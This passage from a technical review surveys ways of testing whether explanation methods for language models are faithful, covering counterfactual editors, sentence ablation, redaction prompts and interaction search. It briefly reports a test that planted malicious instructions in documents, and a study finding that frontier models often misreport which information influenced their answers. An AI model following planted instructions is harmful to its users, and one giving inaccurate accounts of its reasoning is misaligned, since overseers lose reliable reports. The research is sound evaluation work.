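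It's also less clear what counts as out-of-distribution. Hase and colleagues defined it relative to the fine-tuning data. But an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow written requests) has learned from a huge, usually unpublished collection of texts, which may well include redacted documents and garbled sentences. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a damaged prompt is unusual for the model.

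### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, score explanations by rewriting the important words instead of removing them. A second language model, the editor, does the rewriting:

1. The model under study, called the predictor, classifies a text. The class it ranks second becomes the target.
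2. An explanation method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the predicted class over the target.
3. A mask marker replaces the top 10% of tokens. The editor receives the masked text and the target class, and writes a complete text.
4. If the predictor's answer hasn't changed, the procedure repeats with 20, 30, 40 and finally 50% of the tokens masked.

The score is the share of tokens masked when the prediction flips, or 50% if it never does, so lower is better. In the film review, a method that marks "wonderful" and "loved" might let the editor write "the acting is dreadful and I hated every single minute", which would flip the prediction with only 10% of the words changed.

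Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh created the editors by hiding 5 to 50% of the tokens in ordinary texts and training three open language models to restore the original from the masked text and its correct label. When given the other label, an editor writes text that fits the other class. The predictors were two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. One was the released instruction-tuned model, and the other was fine-tuned for each dataset.

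They also tested whether the altered texts were OOD. They computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is higher when the predictor assigns a text lower probability, and used the 99th percentile as a threshold. They counted any altered text above it as OOD, though about 1% of the original texts would also exceed it. The table shows the results for SST-2, averaged over the five levels of masking, with ranges across six explanation methods.

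| What replaces the important tokens | OOD for the instruction-tuned model (%) | OOD for the fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Editor: Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.7 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Editor: Pythia-2.8B | 0.8–2.6 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Editor: GPT-J-6B | 5.2–10.9 | 0.4–2.4 |
| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 19.9–83.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Nothing (attention blocked) | 62.6–80.9 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Mask marker | 93.3–99.5 | 0.0–0.5 |
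| Marker for an unknown word | 97.3–100.0 | 0.6–3.4 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the edited texts were far closer to ordinary texts than the masked texts were. Results were similar on AG News, where 4.5 to 7.8% of edited texts counted as OOD, compared with 86 to 98% of masked texts.

Deleting the tokens chosen by one gradient method made 20% of the texts out-of-distribution (OOD), while deleting those chosen by another made 84% OOD. This is a problem for ordinary removal tests, because they would compare the two methods on sets of texts with very different OOD rates.

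Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude from the last column that fine-tuned models are more resilient to altered inputs. But they also cite research showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual text. If so, the low rates may mean that the test no longer works on these models. The fine-tuned Gemma had never trained on masked reviews, so these reviews were OOD by Hase and colleagues' definition. Yet the test flagged a smaller share of them than the 1% it would flag among untouched reviews.

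The test also favours the editors somewhat, because it detects only improbable text and language models tend to write probable text. The threshold is imprecise too, since the 99th percentile of 200 texts depends on the two or three most unusual ones.

### Which explanation methods did best

These are the average shares of tokens masked, in per cent, across the three editors:

| Explanation method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
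|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L1 norm) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 33.9 | 31.3 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

On the fine-tuned model, the simplest methods did best, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. But the test used a weak version of Integrated Gradients, with only five steps, far fewer than its inventors recommend.

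The differences were much smaller on the instruction-tuned model, partly because the editors often failed to flip its predictions. On SST-2 they flipped at most 34.5% of them, and each failure counted as 50%. On AG News no method consistently beat the random ranking for this model. One set of AG News figures seems to contain an error. With GPT-J as the editor, SHAP's explanations led to a flip in 19% of texts, so the average score can't be below 42.4%, but the published figure is 37.2%.

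Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then checked whether the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the tokens. On the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements in the OOD table led to similar rankings. On the instruction-tuned model, the three editors agreed well, but correlations involving the other four replacements were low. They attribute the low correlations to OOD inputs, which is plausible. But the editors had all learned the same task from the same kind of data, so they may share biases. Their agreement is good evidence that the choice of editor matters little, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

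### What the editor adds

An editor adds new evidence as well as removing the old, so replacing "loved" with "hated" in the film review had a much larger effect than deleting "loved". The editor is given a target class, so it will choose words like "hated".

This can give a good score to an explanation that marks a useful position for an edit instead of an important word. Suppose a method marks "is" in "the acting is wonderful", although that word doesn't affect the prediction. The editor can replace it with "isn't", which may flip the prediction. If it does, the method scores well because "is" was a convenient place to insert a negation.

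The result also depends on which words the editor tends to generate. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor might flip predictions by exploiting the predictor's shortcuts. The editor also writes out the whole text, and the procedure they describe does not force it to copy the visible words exactly.

Even a small, deliberate edit changes more than intended. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence in each question instead, it changed 14.1%. The model was about as sensitive to rewording as to the gender swap, so the first figure alone doesn't show a particular sensitivity to gender.

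They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of the targeted edit. With the same comparison, they still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's random ranking controls for which words the editor changes, but not for the effect of rewriting itself. Having the editor fill the same gaps while keeping the original class could add that control. If many predictions still flipped, the score would partly measure the predictor's general instability. Yang and colleagues found that comparing full probabilities detects effects much better than counting flips, which misses changes such as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85.

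Using existing inputs as counterfactuals also avoids the biases of an editing model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests models' explanations of their own behaviour, takes its counterfactuals from natural data, partly because model-written edits can combine features implausibly. Natural inputs are coherent, but they often differ in several features at once, so they're less suited to isolating the effect of one word.

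### Removing whole sentences and documents

Deleting a word often breaks a sentence, but deleting a whole sentence usually leaves text that a person could have written. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to find which parts of a supplied document led a model to its response. Let $C$ be the document, $Q$ the question, $R$ the original response, and $v$ a list of 0s and 1s that marks which sentences to keep. They measure

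$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C,v),\, Q),$$

the probability that the model would give the same response after reading the shortened document. ContextCite draws 32 random lists, each of which deletes about half the sentences, and fits a sparse linear model to the log-odds of $f(v)$. It is essentially LIME with sentences as features and equal weight for every altered copy.

So few runs are enough because a response usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of runs required grows roughly in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only logarithmically with the document's length. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

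With Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the response's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or occlusion. This test again relies on deletion, but in a second test the researchers already knew which text had influenced the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, and when these changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

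Explaining text output creates a difficulty that doesn't arise with classifiers. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. When ContextCite explains the second statement, it keeps the first visible to the model, which can then work out the age without the source document. ContextCite may therefore attribute the age to no part of the document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that deleting sentences can change the meaning of the rest, but they don't measure how often this happens. If a document says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The shortened text is still fluent, so a likelihood test would miss the problem. Nobody seems to have run a test like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's on the shortened documents.

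Removing whole documents should be safer, since search tools routinely supply language models with different sets of documents. But the explanation becomes coarser, because it can identify the document behind an answer but not the words in it that mattered.

### Telling the model that words are missing

An instruction-tuned model, unlike a BERT classifier, can be told what a redaction marker means. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ask a model to list the words it needs to classify a text, replace those words with "[REDACTED]", and ask it to classify the text again in a separate session. They tell the model that the text may contain redacted words and allow it to answer "unknown". If the listed words were necessary, the model should no longer be able to classify the text.

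The "unknown" option lets the model abstain, which an ordinary classifier can't do. The method also works without access to probabilities. With Llama2-70B, the lists of important words were faithful by this test on two of the four tasks: a simple reading puzzle and judging whether one text entails another. They were not faithful on film reviews or multiple-choice questions about stories.

Two checks bear on whether the redacted prompts were in-distribution. In the first, adding the instruction about redaction barely changed accuracy on complete texts, so the instruction itself did no harm, but this doesn't test how the model handles redacted texts. In the second, the model did the redacting, and the results were similar to those from texts the researchers had redacted using the model's list. The researchers reason that text the model wrote should be in-distribution, and that their own redactions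 therefore cause no problems either.

That argument is indirect, because both kinds of text contain the same marker and the model might react to it in the same odd way. The model had also written the marker only because the prompt required it. A model might answer "unknown" because the text contains many redactions, whichever words they hide. Redacting the same number of random words would help to rule this out.

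*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also replaces words with "[REDACTED]" instead of deleting them, to preserve the grammar. This keeps each word's place in the sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is in-distribution for the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's mask markers did this too, and more than 90% of the resulting texts were OOD for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2. Their prompts didn't explain the markers, so a likelihood test on redaction prompts would show whether explaining the redactions makes a difference.

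### Finding words that act together

Long prompts also make it harder to find combinations of words that matter only together, like "not bad" in the earlier three-word review "Fine, not bad". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for such interactions in prompts with up to about 1,000 words or sentences. They use a Fourier transform, which gives each set of features $T$ the coefficient

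$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S),$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are visible. For $T$ = {not, bad}, the formula adds the probabilities of the four versions of the review that contain both words or neither (2.95 in total), subtracts those of the four that contain exactly one (1.15), and divides by 8. The result is 0.225. Apart from the constant term for the empty set, the next largest coefficient is about 0.14 in size, for "not" alone, so the transform correctly identifies the pair.

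A prompt with 100 words has about 79 million possible groups of up to five words. SPEX assumes that only a few of these groups have large coefficients. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that it can identify those few without testing every group. This still takes about 20,000 runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs, because decision trees learn such nested patterns well. It needs only about a tenth as many runs as SPEX.

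In its text experiments, SPEX replaces missing words or sentences with the marker "[UNK]", including in prompts to instruction-tuned models. One of these models, GPT-4o mini, was wrong 92.1% of the time on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the finding comes from prompts with many words replaced by "[UNK]", and the published prompt doesn't tell the model what "[UNK]" means.

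Both teams judge their explanations by how well they predict the model's output on new random masks, and call this faithfulness. On questions with 64 to 127 sentences of context, SPEX explained 63% of the variation in output and LIME explained 53%. But every prompt in this test is masked. If the model reacts to masked prompts in a strange but predictable way, an explanation that captures that reaction will score well but may still be wrong about the complete prompt.

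Nobody seems to have checked whether these prompts are in-distribution, and Kang and colleagues don't list this among their limitations. The OOD rate of 97 to 100% for unknown-word markers in Gemma suggests that many would fail a likelihood test, though Gemma is a different model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an outside assessment, considers SPEX highly transferable but notes that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets. It also points out that the human markings used to check SPEX's results are a flat list, which doesn't show which facts have to be combined.

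### Current practice with frontier models

For the most capable closed models, a practical test is to remove a whole piece of information and ask again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) give a model a question together with a source that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. If the model gives that answer, they withhold the source and collect four new answers. They count the source as influential if at most one of the four matches the original answer, and as not influential if at least three do. They exclude cases where exactly two match.

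This test requires neither probabilities nor a marker. When there is only one source, the altered prompt is just the question, so no likelihood test is needed to show that it is a normal prompt. Repeating the question reduces the risk of mistaking random variation for influence. However, the test applies only to parts of a prompt that can be removed without damaging the rest.

Zhou and colleagues used the test to check whether models correctly report what influenced them. They asked eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming the information they had relied on. Nine named the user's suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Average accuracy over the two kinds of case ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 across the models, where 0.50 is chance.

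Zhou and colleagues improved this for open models by fine-tuning each model on its own answers, with the final statement corrected to match the test. The score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. They call this counterfactual training, but it teaches a model to report influence, whereas the Counterfactual Training of Hase and colleagues teaches a model to handle missing words. It requires access to the weights, so someone who only has a closed model's interface can't rely on the model's own account and has to remove the information and ask again.
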